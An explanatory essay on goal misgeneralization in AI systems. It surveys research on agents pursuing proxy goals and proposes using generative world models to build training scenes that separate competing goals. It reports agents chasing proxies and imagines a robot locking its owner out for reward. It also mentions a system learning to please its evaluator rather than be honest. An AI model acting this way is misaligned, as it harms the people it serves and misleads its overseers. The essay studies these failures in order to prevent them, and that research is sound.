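# Using generative world models to create training situations that reveal which goal an AI system should pursue

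## The problem and the proposal

Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue a goal that nobody intended. It can happen whenever the training situations fit more than one goal. One proposed remedy uses generative models, which can now turn a written request into an explorable video scene or a small program with its own rules. Developers would use such a model to create situations in which the competing goals call for different actions. They would then decide which action is right in each situation and train the system on these examples.

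### How a system learns the wrong goal

Most research on the problem uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The program that acts is called the agent, and its policy gives the probability that it takes each available action in each state of its surroundings. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, given the state s, the action a and the state s′ that follows. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) equates a goal with a reward function. This is convenient, but the agent does not keep the reward function after training. It has only a policy that earned a lot of reward in the situations that came up during training.

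*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of what can go wrong. In one, a mouse runs through a randomly generated maze to reach a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese anywhere in the maze, but the researchers always put it in the upper right corner during training. The mouse became good at mazes, but when the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and ran to the upper right corner. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only reaching the cheese. But in every training maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the first goal over the second. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a wrong goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended one in most training situations.

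Misgeneralization differs from two more familiar failures. If the mouse bumped into walls, it would have lost its capability. If its designers had mistakenly rewarded it for reaching the corner, the failure would be misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists misspecification and misgeneralization as separate ways for AI systems to become misaligned. One can tell them apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. The score is high if the reward was misspecified and, as Langosco and colleagues point out, low if the goal misgeneralized.

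An agent that has learned the wrong goal can earn very little reward in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one run to the next. In training it had a partner that knew the order, and following the partner worked. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following, although each wrong sphere reduced its reward and it could observe the loss. An agent that did nothing would have earned more. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which lost less reward than following the wrong partner.

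The problem extends beyond mazes and reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3, in which the model first asks for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. The ten examples had fitted "find the value, asking where necessary" and "ask something, then answer" equally well.

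Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour in some setting can be viewed as solving the corresponding task, so none of this requires a hidden desire. The goal sometimes describes the behaviour only loosely. For example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that one of the mouse networks from the earlier experiments goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

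### Why ordinary variety does not help

The mouse had trained on a huge variety of mazes, but the cheese was always in the same corner. In CoinRun, another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent has to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. At test time the agent ran to the right-hand end and mostly skipped coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner worked less well, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. That makes sense if a mouse that heads for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is two squares away.

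An agent can learn the wrong goal even when training contains some evidence against it. In a small grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed, collecting fewer apples as a result. Shields had never earned reward, so training did contain evidence that collecting them was not the goal, but an agent that pursued shields still did well enough. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps experienced periods without monsters and did not have this problem.

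The evidence so far is discouraging on whether developers could instead predict which goal a system will learn and worry only about the bad cases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also used mazes and the same learning algorithm, but shape tended to matter more than colour in their agents. They trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The preferences were orderly enough that a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Brown and Young can also forecast much of this from the training history, so prediction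 may improve. When they trained an agent first on one goal and then on another, the preferences from the first stage partly survived the second. Adding corrective situations only at the end of training might therefore leave some of the proxy goal in place, though Brown and Young did not test that case.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. It also covers a special case in which the proxy goal is the approval of the evaluator who supplies the feedback. If that evaluator can err, the system may learn to imitate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even when every evaluation in training was correct.

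### The half-full cup

Suppose a household robot learns to clear tables from examples in which every table starts with only rubbish on it, such as greasy napkins and empty cans, and ends up bare. Both "throw away rubbish" and "empty the table" fit these examples as goal hypotheses, meaning candidate accounts of what the robot should achieve. A thousand more examples with only rubbish on the table, in other kitchens and with other brands of can, would still fit both.

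Someone drinking tea leaves a half-full cup on the table to answer the doorbell. A robot whose goal is to throw away rubbish leaves the cup where it is, but one whose goal is to empty the table pours the tea down the sink. This is a distinguishing situation, one in which acting well for one goal hypothesis means acting badly for the other. A few such situations in training could have ruled out "empty the table".

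Whether the cup is worth keeping depends mostly on things that aren't on the table. If its owner had left for work eight hours earlier, the tea would be rubbish and the two goals would again lead to the same action. A useful training situation therefore has to include some sign that the owner is coming back, such as an open door or voices in the hall.

This particular scene would be easy to stage in a real kitchen, but someone has to think of it first, and for most proxy goals nobody has thought of a suitable scene. Other scenes are rare, or are ones no developer wants to stage with a half-trained robot, such as a table with somebody's heart medication on it. These problems explain the interest in generating scenes artificially.

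### World models and other generators

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next from what has happened so far and the action taken. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong et al., 2026) expresses it as two probability distributions. The first, p(s′ | s, a), gives the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. The second, p(o | s), gives what the agent observes, such as a camera image, when the world is in state s. Sampling from the two in turn, with the agent's policy choosing each action, produces a rollout, which is one run of the agent through a simulated world.

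Unlike an ordinary video generator, an interactive world model responds to actions. A video generator takes a description and returns a finished clip. The clip could show a robot throwing the tea away or leaving it, but the robot being trained could not choose which. An interactive model generates the scene frame by frame and takes in actions along the way, so the policy faces the consequences of what it does. Google DeepMind's Genie models work this way, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest in October. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) explains that generating an environment frame by frame is generally harder than generating a whole video, because inaccuracies accumulate and the model must also refer back to what it showed earlier whenever someone returns to a place.

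Robotics has long used another kind of simulator, in which programmers write the rules by hand. Zhang and colleagues compare these simulators with learned world models. With explicit rules, researchers can repeat a situation exactly, change one factor while holding the rest fixed, and test automatically that the rules and rewards work properly. Learned world models lack much of this control but cover a wider range of situations. In the cup example, a hand-coded simulator can include liquids, doorbells and people who get up and come back only if someone has programmed them. A learned model may have picked up all of these from video, but it has no code that researchers could check to confirm that the tea stays in the cup. In some hybrid systems, a program fixes the rules and a language model fills in the contents. Here, "generator" means any model that produces situations on request, whether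 as video, text or program code.

An interactive video model does not supply the goal. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 simulates the consequences of an agent's actions without any information about what the agent is trying to achieve. It can show the tea going down the sink, but a person, or another model standing in for one, has to judge whether that was a mistake. This judgement about which behaviour is right in a situation is the situation's label.

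### The argument for the proposal

The proposal is to list the goal hypotheses that fit the training so far, look for a situation that distinguishes them, have a generator produce it, obtain a label, and train the policy there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to stating this proposal. They assume that developers can train in distinguishing situations once they have identified them, but not that anyone knows the proxy goal in advance. They name simulators, generative models such as the first Genie, and world models as ways to do this training. They also assume that the reward is reliable in those situations, though they concede that in practice reward functions may be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

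Spelled out, the argument has six premises.

1. *The rival goals differ somewhere, measurably.* There is some situation in which they call for different actions, and the difference is large enough to show up in a reward or in a person's judgement. If two goals never come apart, choosing between them is idle.
2. *Search can find such situations.* The cup was easy because the story named both goals first. In a real system there may be many candidate goals, some of which nobody has put into words.
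3. *Someone can give the right verdict on an imagined situation.* The person who labels the scene has to work out that the tea's owner is coming back, and to say what they would want in a real kitchen.
4. *A generator can be steered to produce one.* A request for a half-full cup and an open front door has to yield both, and the cup must not come out empty.
5. *The simulation is right about what matters.* Wrong wood grain on the table does no harm. If the cup empties itself while the robot looks away, the right answer changes.
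6. *What the system learns there carries over to reality.* The robot should learn to spare other people's drinks, and not to spare objects with the slightly soft edges that generated cups happen to have.

If all six hold, training on generated situations should make the system more likely to pursue the intended goal outside them. If the search finds nothing or the generator cannot produce the scene, the attempt wastes time and computing power but leaves the robot no worse than before. A wrong label or a simulation error, such as a cup that empties itself, does more damage because training then pushes the policy toward the wrong goal in the situations developers chose for correcting it.

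A more modest version uses the situations only for testing. Langosco and colleagues built such a test by hand in CoinRun. The agent's habit of running to the end of the level fitted both "move right" and "move to the wall", so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which showed that it was following "move right". The agent doesn't learn from a test like this, so it cannot pick up bad habits from it. The test still depends on the agent behaving in the simulation as it would outside.

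## When a situation tells two goals apart

A developer can see at a glance that the half-full cup distinguishes two goals, but a program sorting through thousands of generated scenes needs a test it can compute. Several possible tests exist, and they don't always select the same scenes.

### The formal definition

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each situation a level and write it θ. In their version of the maze game, a level fixes the walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. They write R for the true goal and R̃ for the proxy goal. V(π; θ, R) is the expected return of policy π in level θ when rewards come from R. A policy is optimal for a goal in a level if no other policy has a higher expected return there. Ties are common, so a goal often has more than one optimal policy in a level.

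A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In symbols, where "argmax" stands for the set of policies that reach the maximum and ⊆ means "lies entirely inside":

argmax V(π; θ, R̃) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ, R)

A level is *C-distinguishing*, for some number C ≥ 0, if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal:

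max V(π′; θ, R) − V(π; θ, R) > C

The left-hand side is the policy's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for that level. If C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal loses some reward there, but at most C.

The definition takes policies that are optimal for the proxy goal and measures how much reward they lose under the true goal. It doesn't do the reverse because training rewards the true goal. A level can therefore discourage the proxy goal only if pursuing the proxy goal there loses some of that reward.

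In one maze, the mouse can reach the cheese, but walls close off the corner. If the mouse should go to the cheese and "go to the corner" is the proxy, this maze is distinguishing. No policy can reach the corner, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including those that never reach the cheese. If the mouse should instead go to the corner and "go to the cheese" is the proxy, the same maze is non-distinguishing, because every policy earns zero true reward and going to the cheese loses nothing.

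The full name of the category is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". It includes "possibly" because a mouse can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still have low regret. Suppose a reward shrinks by 1% for every step after the first, the cheese is 10 steps away, and the route to it through the corner takes 14. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese earns 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. Once a mouse has taken the shortest path to the corner, anything it does next is equally good by the proxy goal. If it stays there, its regret is about 0.91. If it carries on to the cheese, its regret is only about 0.04, so training in this maze would hardly correct it.

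*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a stricter pair of definitions. Two goals are ambiguous if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation. The proxy goal is substantially divergent if, in some other situation, *all* policies that are optimal for it are very suboptimal for the true goal. The maze with the 14-step detour fails this test, but the half-full cup passes because no robot can empty the table and leave the cup on it. The stricter test seems better for choosing training scenes where a scene can meet it, because every optimal policy for the proxy goal then does badly on the true goal.

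### How much one choice reveals

Those definitions assume the true goal is known, which suits the maze. But the developers of a household robot may be unsure which goal its owners want it to pursue, or which goal the robot learned in training. They then need situations in which the owners' or the robot's choice is good evidence about the goal.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, study robots that learn a person's reward function by showing the person several behaviours and asking which is best. They rate a question by its information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function, and show that it equals

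H(answer) − average of H(answer | goal)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. H(answer) is the uncertainty about what the person will say, and H(answer | goal) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the person's goal. A good question has a high H(answer), because the answer is hard to predict, and a low H(answer | goal), because the person finds the question easy to answer.

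Suppose the developers think "throw away rubbish" and "empty the table" are equally likely, and that people pick the behaviour that fits their goal 95% of the time. On an ordinary table with only rubbish on it, a person with either goal will say "clear everything" with 95% probability. The answer has an entropy of 0.29 bits whether or not the developers know the goal, so the information gain is 0 bits.

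With the half-full cup, a person who wants only rubbish thrown away says "leave the cup" with 95% probability, and a person who wants an empty table says it with 5% probability. Averaged over the two goals, the probability is 50%, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the same 0.29 bits leaves an information gain of about 0.71 bits.

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each goal by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the answer under that goal, then dividing by the sum of these products. If the person says "leave the cup", the products are 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for "throw away rubbish" and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for "empty the table". The first product is 95% of the sum, so the probability of "throw away rubbish" rises from 50% to 95%. A second such answer would raise it to 99.7% if errors in the two answers are independent. If the person overlooked the open front door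 both times, the second answer adds no evidence.

The 95% figure is an assumption, but one can tie it to how much the person cares. Bıyık and colleagues use a standard model in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the value gap, which is the difference in reward under the person's goal. The person chooses at random when the gap is 0, picks the better option 73% of the time when it is 1, and picks it 95% of the time when it is 2.94.

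### Different actions, regret and information

Whether two goals call for different actions is the simplest test of a scene, but a poor one on its own. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and asks its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Owners with different tastes would prefer different speeds, but the two speeds look the same and no owner would mind much which one the robot used, so the answer is close to random.

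The following table applies the choice model to this case and some others. It assumes that the two hypotheses start out equally likely, unless otherwise noted, and that the gap for the plate is 0.1 in favour of one speed or the other.

| Situation | Do the best actions differ? | Reward lost by acting on the wrong goal | Information from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with only rubbish | No | 0 | 0 bits |
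| Half-full cup | Yes | 2.94 | 0.71 bits |
| Half-full cup, when developers are already 99% sure of the goal | Yes | 2.94 | 0.04 bits |
| Plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second | Yes | 0.1 | 0.002 bits |
| Crumpled receipt, with an owner who minds clutter either a lot or barely | No | 0 | 0.19 bits |

The receipt is an exception. Both owners want it thrown away, so a robot that mistakes one for the other still handles it correctly. The owner who minds a lot will say so 95% of the time and the other only 52% of the time, so the answer is evidence about which owner it is, but it doesn't help the robot decide what to do with receipts.

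Getting this kind of information can require many expensive human answers. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food in a small grid, doesn't know which foods its owner likes, and has time for only four moves. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so only questions about the apple and the corn can help the robot choose. Their method therefore finds the two plausible policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, and selects the question that reveals most about that difference.

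In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) use a similar criterion to pick whole environments for a person to demonstrate a task in. They look for the environment where the best policy under current beliefs about the reward still has the highest expected regret. One advantage is that this rules out environments where no reward can be reached, because even the best possible policy earns nothing there and regret is zero.

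Bıyık and colleagues also identify a serious flaw in volume removal, a popular earlier method that looks for questions whose answers should rule out as many reward functions as possible. They prove that its score is highest when all the options are identical, because then the answer is as unpredictable as it can be. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to get stuck before finding it.

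Which measure is best depends on what the developers don't know. If they are sure of the intended goal and have a reliable reward for it, more information about that goal doesn't help them, and they want scenes in which the current policy has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this case, which is why they train on high-regret levels. The third row of the table shows why choosing scenes for information would mislead developers in this position. A robot that pours away the tea needs correcting even if its developers are already certain that it shouldn't. Developers who are instead trying to find out what people want, or which goal a finished policy has learned, need information, preferably about differences that matter.

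### Goals that no situation can separate

Some pairs of reward functions have the same optimal behaviour in every environment. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, gives the clearest account of these pairs. In most of this research, the observer sees the agent in one fixed environment, meaning a set of states and actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) instead lets the observer choose a series of environments.

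Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment. They prove that this holds whenever multiplying all the rewards in one function by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states will behave like one with rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, much as prices in cents lead to the same purchases as prices in dollars. No generator can produce a scene that separates these two functions, and no such scene is needed because both functions express the same goal.

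Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If rewards can instead depend on the whole step from one state to the next, potential shaping is another harmless family of changes, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. For example, it could reward a robot for picking up a can and penalize it for putting the can back. Over a whole run, the added rewards cancel out except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

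If a reward function gives every state the same reward, every policy is optimal for it, so no series of observations can rule it out. An agent with this reward function has no preferences, and Amin and Singh do not require their method to recognise such an agent.

They call all of this representational unidentifiability. They distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, in which two goals do differ but the environments so far have not revealed the difference. The mouse that always found cheese in the corner is an example of the experimental kind.

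### What changing the environment settles

Amin and Singh illustrate the difference with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Watching it longer in the same maze would not settle which is true, but moving the walls does. In one new layout, the agent's behavior reveals that y is rewarding too. In another, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which shows how it trades off the two rewards.

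If the observer can set the probability of every transition, this approach can recover the whole reward function, apart from the choice of units. The observer first makes the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, and repeats this with different pairs until the best and worst states are clear. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The α at which the agent switches between staying and gambling determines the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

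No one can build a kitchen where a half-full cup leads to any chosen outcomes with any chosen probabilities, so Amin and Singh also tested a weaker observer who could only place walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of 1,300 attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

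A single environment is not enough to identify an agent's goal, partly because the agent may take an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. A robot that carries cans to the bin might value the carrying or having the cans in the bin. If somebody jams the lid, a robot that values only the result will stop. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, formalise this for agents that choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions. In a single environment, one can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward function that explains the agent's behaviour perfectly. Observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines its reward function up to a constant.

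Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for "sufficiently different" in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each environment, the agent's choices give linear equations that link the reward to the unknown long-run values of the states. With n states and two environments, there are 2n unknown values. The reward is fixed up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, leaving one degree of freedom. Repainting the kitchen adds nothing to the rank because, unlike a jammed bin lid, it doesn't change the transition probabilities. The test needs accurate probabilities because small errors in them can change the rank.

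### What it leaves open

Rolland and colleagues also prove a negative result. If some part of the world, such as the weather or customer demand, changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward function. Suppose a robot earns reward for throwing away rubbish and also for every minute its owner is out. In any kitchen where it cannot influence the owner's movements, the extra reward is the same for every policy, so the robot behaves exactly like one that cares only about rubbish. The extra goal becomes harmful if the robot is given control of the front door lock, because it could then lock its owner out to earn more reward. Only a scene in which it controls the lock could reveal the problem, and it is much safer to simulate that scene than to stage it.

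Two reward functions can also fit the same behaviour when the odds stay the same throughout training. Suppose carrying a cup to the sink ends in a spill 10% of the time. The true reward is −10 for a spill and 2 for a clean trip, which averages 0.8. A reward of 8 for a spill and 0 for a clean trip also averages 0.8, so both fit all the same behaviour. On a wet floor where half the trips end in a spill, the averages are −4 and 4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's odds change between training and use, a reward function that fits the training behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected value in the new setting. The result requires that the reward can vary with the outcome of an action, but it is a good reason to vary the physics of generated scenes as well as their contents. It is also one reason a simulator with the wrong odds is a problem.

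Everything so far assumes that the person or agent being observed chooses at least roughly in line with its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Someone who always picks the best option by a reward function R behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option by −R, the same function with every sign reversed. This is true in every environment, so observing more varied environments cannot tell the two apart. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. They conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions about what people want or how they choose, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

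The 95% in the table example assumes that an owner who says "leave the cup" doesn't secretly want the tea poured away and keep choosing wrongly. Nobody is likely to doubt this, but if developers thought a labeller was just as likely to get 95% of answers wrong as right, the answer about the cup would on its own yield 0 bits. Ordinary tables would then become useful after all, because they could show whether the labeller chooses sensibly. If developers take for granted that nobody wants to keep greasy napkins, a labeller who wants them thrown away is evidently choosing sensibly. Even so, a labeller who is right about napkins may still make other mistakes, such as failing to notice that the front door is open.

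## Searching hand-built environments for distinguishing situations

If a search for distinguishing situations fails in a hand-built simulator, the cause must be the search, the reward or the training, because the simulator follows its own rules exactly. Researchers have searched such simulators for roads where a designer's reward function makes a car drive badly, mazes where an expert's route reveals the most, and levels where an agent loses the most reward.

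### Where a written reward goes wrong

The designer of a reward function usually has a few situations in mind and checks that it works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function only as evidence about what the designer wants. Suppose a designer gives the household robot one point for every object it removes from the table, and tests this on tables with only rubbish on them. A function that also deducted five points for removing a half-full cup would have led to the same behaviour in every test. The robot should therefore consider both functions equally likely, unless it already had a reason to prefer one.

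The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in their tests. If w̃ is the written reward, w* the intended one and M the test environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × the return, scored by w*, of a robot that follows w̃ in M)

The number β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer might write any function, so the written function gives no evidence about w*. Bayes' rule turns the formula into a probability for each possible w*.

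Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a small grid world whose designer had thought of dirt, grass and a target, but had forgotten about lava. The new maps were 5% lava. The robot sampled reward functions that fitted the designer's tests and planned for the worst of them. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward function literally. But the same caution would also keep it away from unfamiliar things that were good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that solving this would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

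He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed a way to ask them. Each question is a new environment, and the designer answers with a revised reward function. A round goes as follows:

1. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments seen so far, or just in the newest one.
2. The program updates its beliefs about the intended reward, which it stores as a sample of 500 candidate functions.
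3. It draws 64 new environments at random and plans the best behaviour for every candidate in each of them, which makes 32,000 planning problems and takes about four minutes.
4. It shows the designer the environment with the highest information gain about the intended reward.

To keep the third step manageable, the program pretends that the designer will answer with exactly the right function.

He and Dragan tested this on a simplified motorway, where a car has to merge into the leftmost lane past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as progress and distance from other cars. There were 274,000 possible layouts for development and 91,000 for deployment, too many for a designer to look through. The researchers compared their method with showing random layouts and with showing the layouts that had the most traffic and cones close to the car.

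They first used simulated designers, whose true reward function they had set themselves. Their method led to lower regret in the deployment layouts than either alternative. Some of the useful layouts looked easy. One had only two other cars on the road, but the current reward function still made the car crash.

They then recruited 14 robotics experts, who wrote 36 reward functions between them over four rounds. Nobody knows an expert's true reward function, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. Their method again did best, with the fewest violations on average. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the study was small, all the experts came from He and Dragan's institution, and the rules miss some bad driving, such as tailgating.

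The experts also gave some of the worst ratings to drives in which the car broke no rule, including several in which it narrowly missed another car. This is a good argument against searching for rule violations alone, which can find only the kinds of failure that somebody has already described.

He and Dragan mention that the environments could come from a generative model of the world, but say that obtaining realistic ones is an open problem. Even their motorway environment has layouts in which other cars drive into the cones. A search for informative scenes doesn't filter these out, so the designer will spend a round on an unrealistic scene if it separates the candidates well.

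### Choosing where to watch an expert

Many people who could not write a reward function could still demonstrate a task. Kleine Buening and colleagues let a program choose the environment for each demonstration, using the criterion described earlier. If T is an environment and P is the program's current belief about the reward function R, the program chooses the T that achieves

max over T of min over π of E[max V(π′; T, R) − V(π; T, R)]

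where E averages over the reward functions in P, and the expression in square brackets is the regret of policy π under R. The chosen environment is the one where even the best compromise between the candidate goals loses the most.

In the kitchen, suppose that "throw away rubbish" and "empty the table" are equally likely and that handling the half-full cup wrongly reduces the reward by 2.94 under either goal. Pouring the tea away and leaving it both have an expected regret of 1.47, so the rule selects this scene over a table with only rubbish, where the regret is 0. Once the program is 99% sure of the goal, the lowest expected regret in the cup scene falls to 0.03. If the lowest expected regret is 0 in every available environment, the program can stop, because Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the average of the remaining reward functions then leads to optimal behaviour in all those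 environments. The proof doesn't cover other environments.

Their clearest result comes from a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava. The program could move the walls but not the goals or the lava. In a fixed maze the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so further demonstrations there could never reveal the other two. The program arranged the walls so that the expert had to visit a goal the program hadn't yet found. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Random walls did much worse, partly because some trapped the expert. In a second version of the maze, eight random layouts failed to reveal all three goals even when the researchers ruled out walls that would trap the expert.

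The results were less clear when the tasks required continuous movement. Kleine Buening and colleagues used another maze and three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). They made variants of each task by adding walls or by changing gravity and the body's proportions. Every method received 50 demonstrations. For the methods that infer a reward, the researchers then used that reward to train a new policy in ten variants not used for the demonstrations. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

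| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Random choice scored slightly higher on Hopper and HalfCheetah, though within the margin of error. On Swimmer, plain imitation scored highest, apparently because the same movements worked in all the variants. Much of the benefit seems to come from having several environments, and choosing them carefully seems to help when many of them reveal little. In the maze task, for example, one of the 20 environments available for demonstrations had an agent that could not move, and the search avoided it in all five runs.

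The selection rule was also at a disadvantage in these tasks because it had only one estimate of the reward function from each environment so far, rather than a probability distribution over reward functions. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the algorithm that produced these estimates unstable. The number of policies the program has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### An adversary that needs no list of goals

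The programs of He and Dragan and of Kleine Buening and colleagues both start with a set of possible reward functions. If the intended one isn't in the set, or close to something in it, choosing better environments won't help much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training reward is right and looking for levels where the agent fails to earn it. Such a search can find a maze with the cheese away from the corner even if nobody has thought of "go to the corner" as a possible goal.

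Their approach comes from unsupervised environment design, which Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) describe in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* as training an agent alongside an environment generator that develops with it and produces harder environments as the agent improves. The method is usually used to make agents more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that it can also affect which goal the agent learns, and proved two theorems that explain why.

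The first theorem is about ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution Λ and tries to raise the average return V(π; Λ, R). Suppose that a share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing, that a larger share β of the levels in deployment are, and that all the others are non-distinguishing. Suppose also that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. If α ≤ ε, then one of the policies at which training may stop is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and has

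V(π; Λ_deploy, R) < max V(π′; Λ_deploy, R) − βC

The proof uses an agent that always follows the most harmful policy among those optimal for the proxy goal. This agent loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is too little to rule it out. In deployment it loses more than C in a fraction β of levels. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training gets within 0.01 of the best return, the agent may look nearly perfect. If every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.5, the same agent loses more than half a point per level, out of a possible 1. The theorem shows only that ordinary training allows this outcome, and its likelihood depends on which policies the learning algorithm tends to produce.

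The second theorem is about training against an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent has the highest regret. If G(π; Λ, R) is the agent's regret averaged over Λ, the aim of training is now to make the worst case as good as possible:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ, R)

If training gets within ε of this minimum, then for every distribution over the same set of levels,

V(π; Λ_deploy, R) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy, R) − ε

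An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, its regret is at most ε in every level, however rare the level was in the original training data. This argument doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so the guarantee holds for every proxy goal. If the search is imperfect but the adversary's levels always come within η of the highest regret, the bound rises only to ε + η.

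The guarantee depends on the agent seeing everything relevant about the level. Suppose two kitchens look identical to the robot, but the owner of the tea is coming back in only one of them. No policy is right in both, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that once regret has fallen to this floor on every level, the adversary picks only levels where the agent can't improve, and learning stalls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. If the floor is 0.3, the robot could still lose up to 0.3 + ε in deployment, even if deployment contains no ambiguous kitchens.

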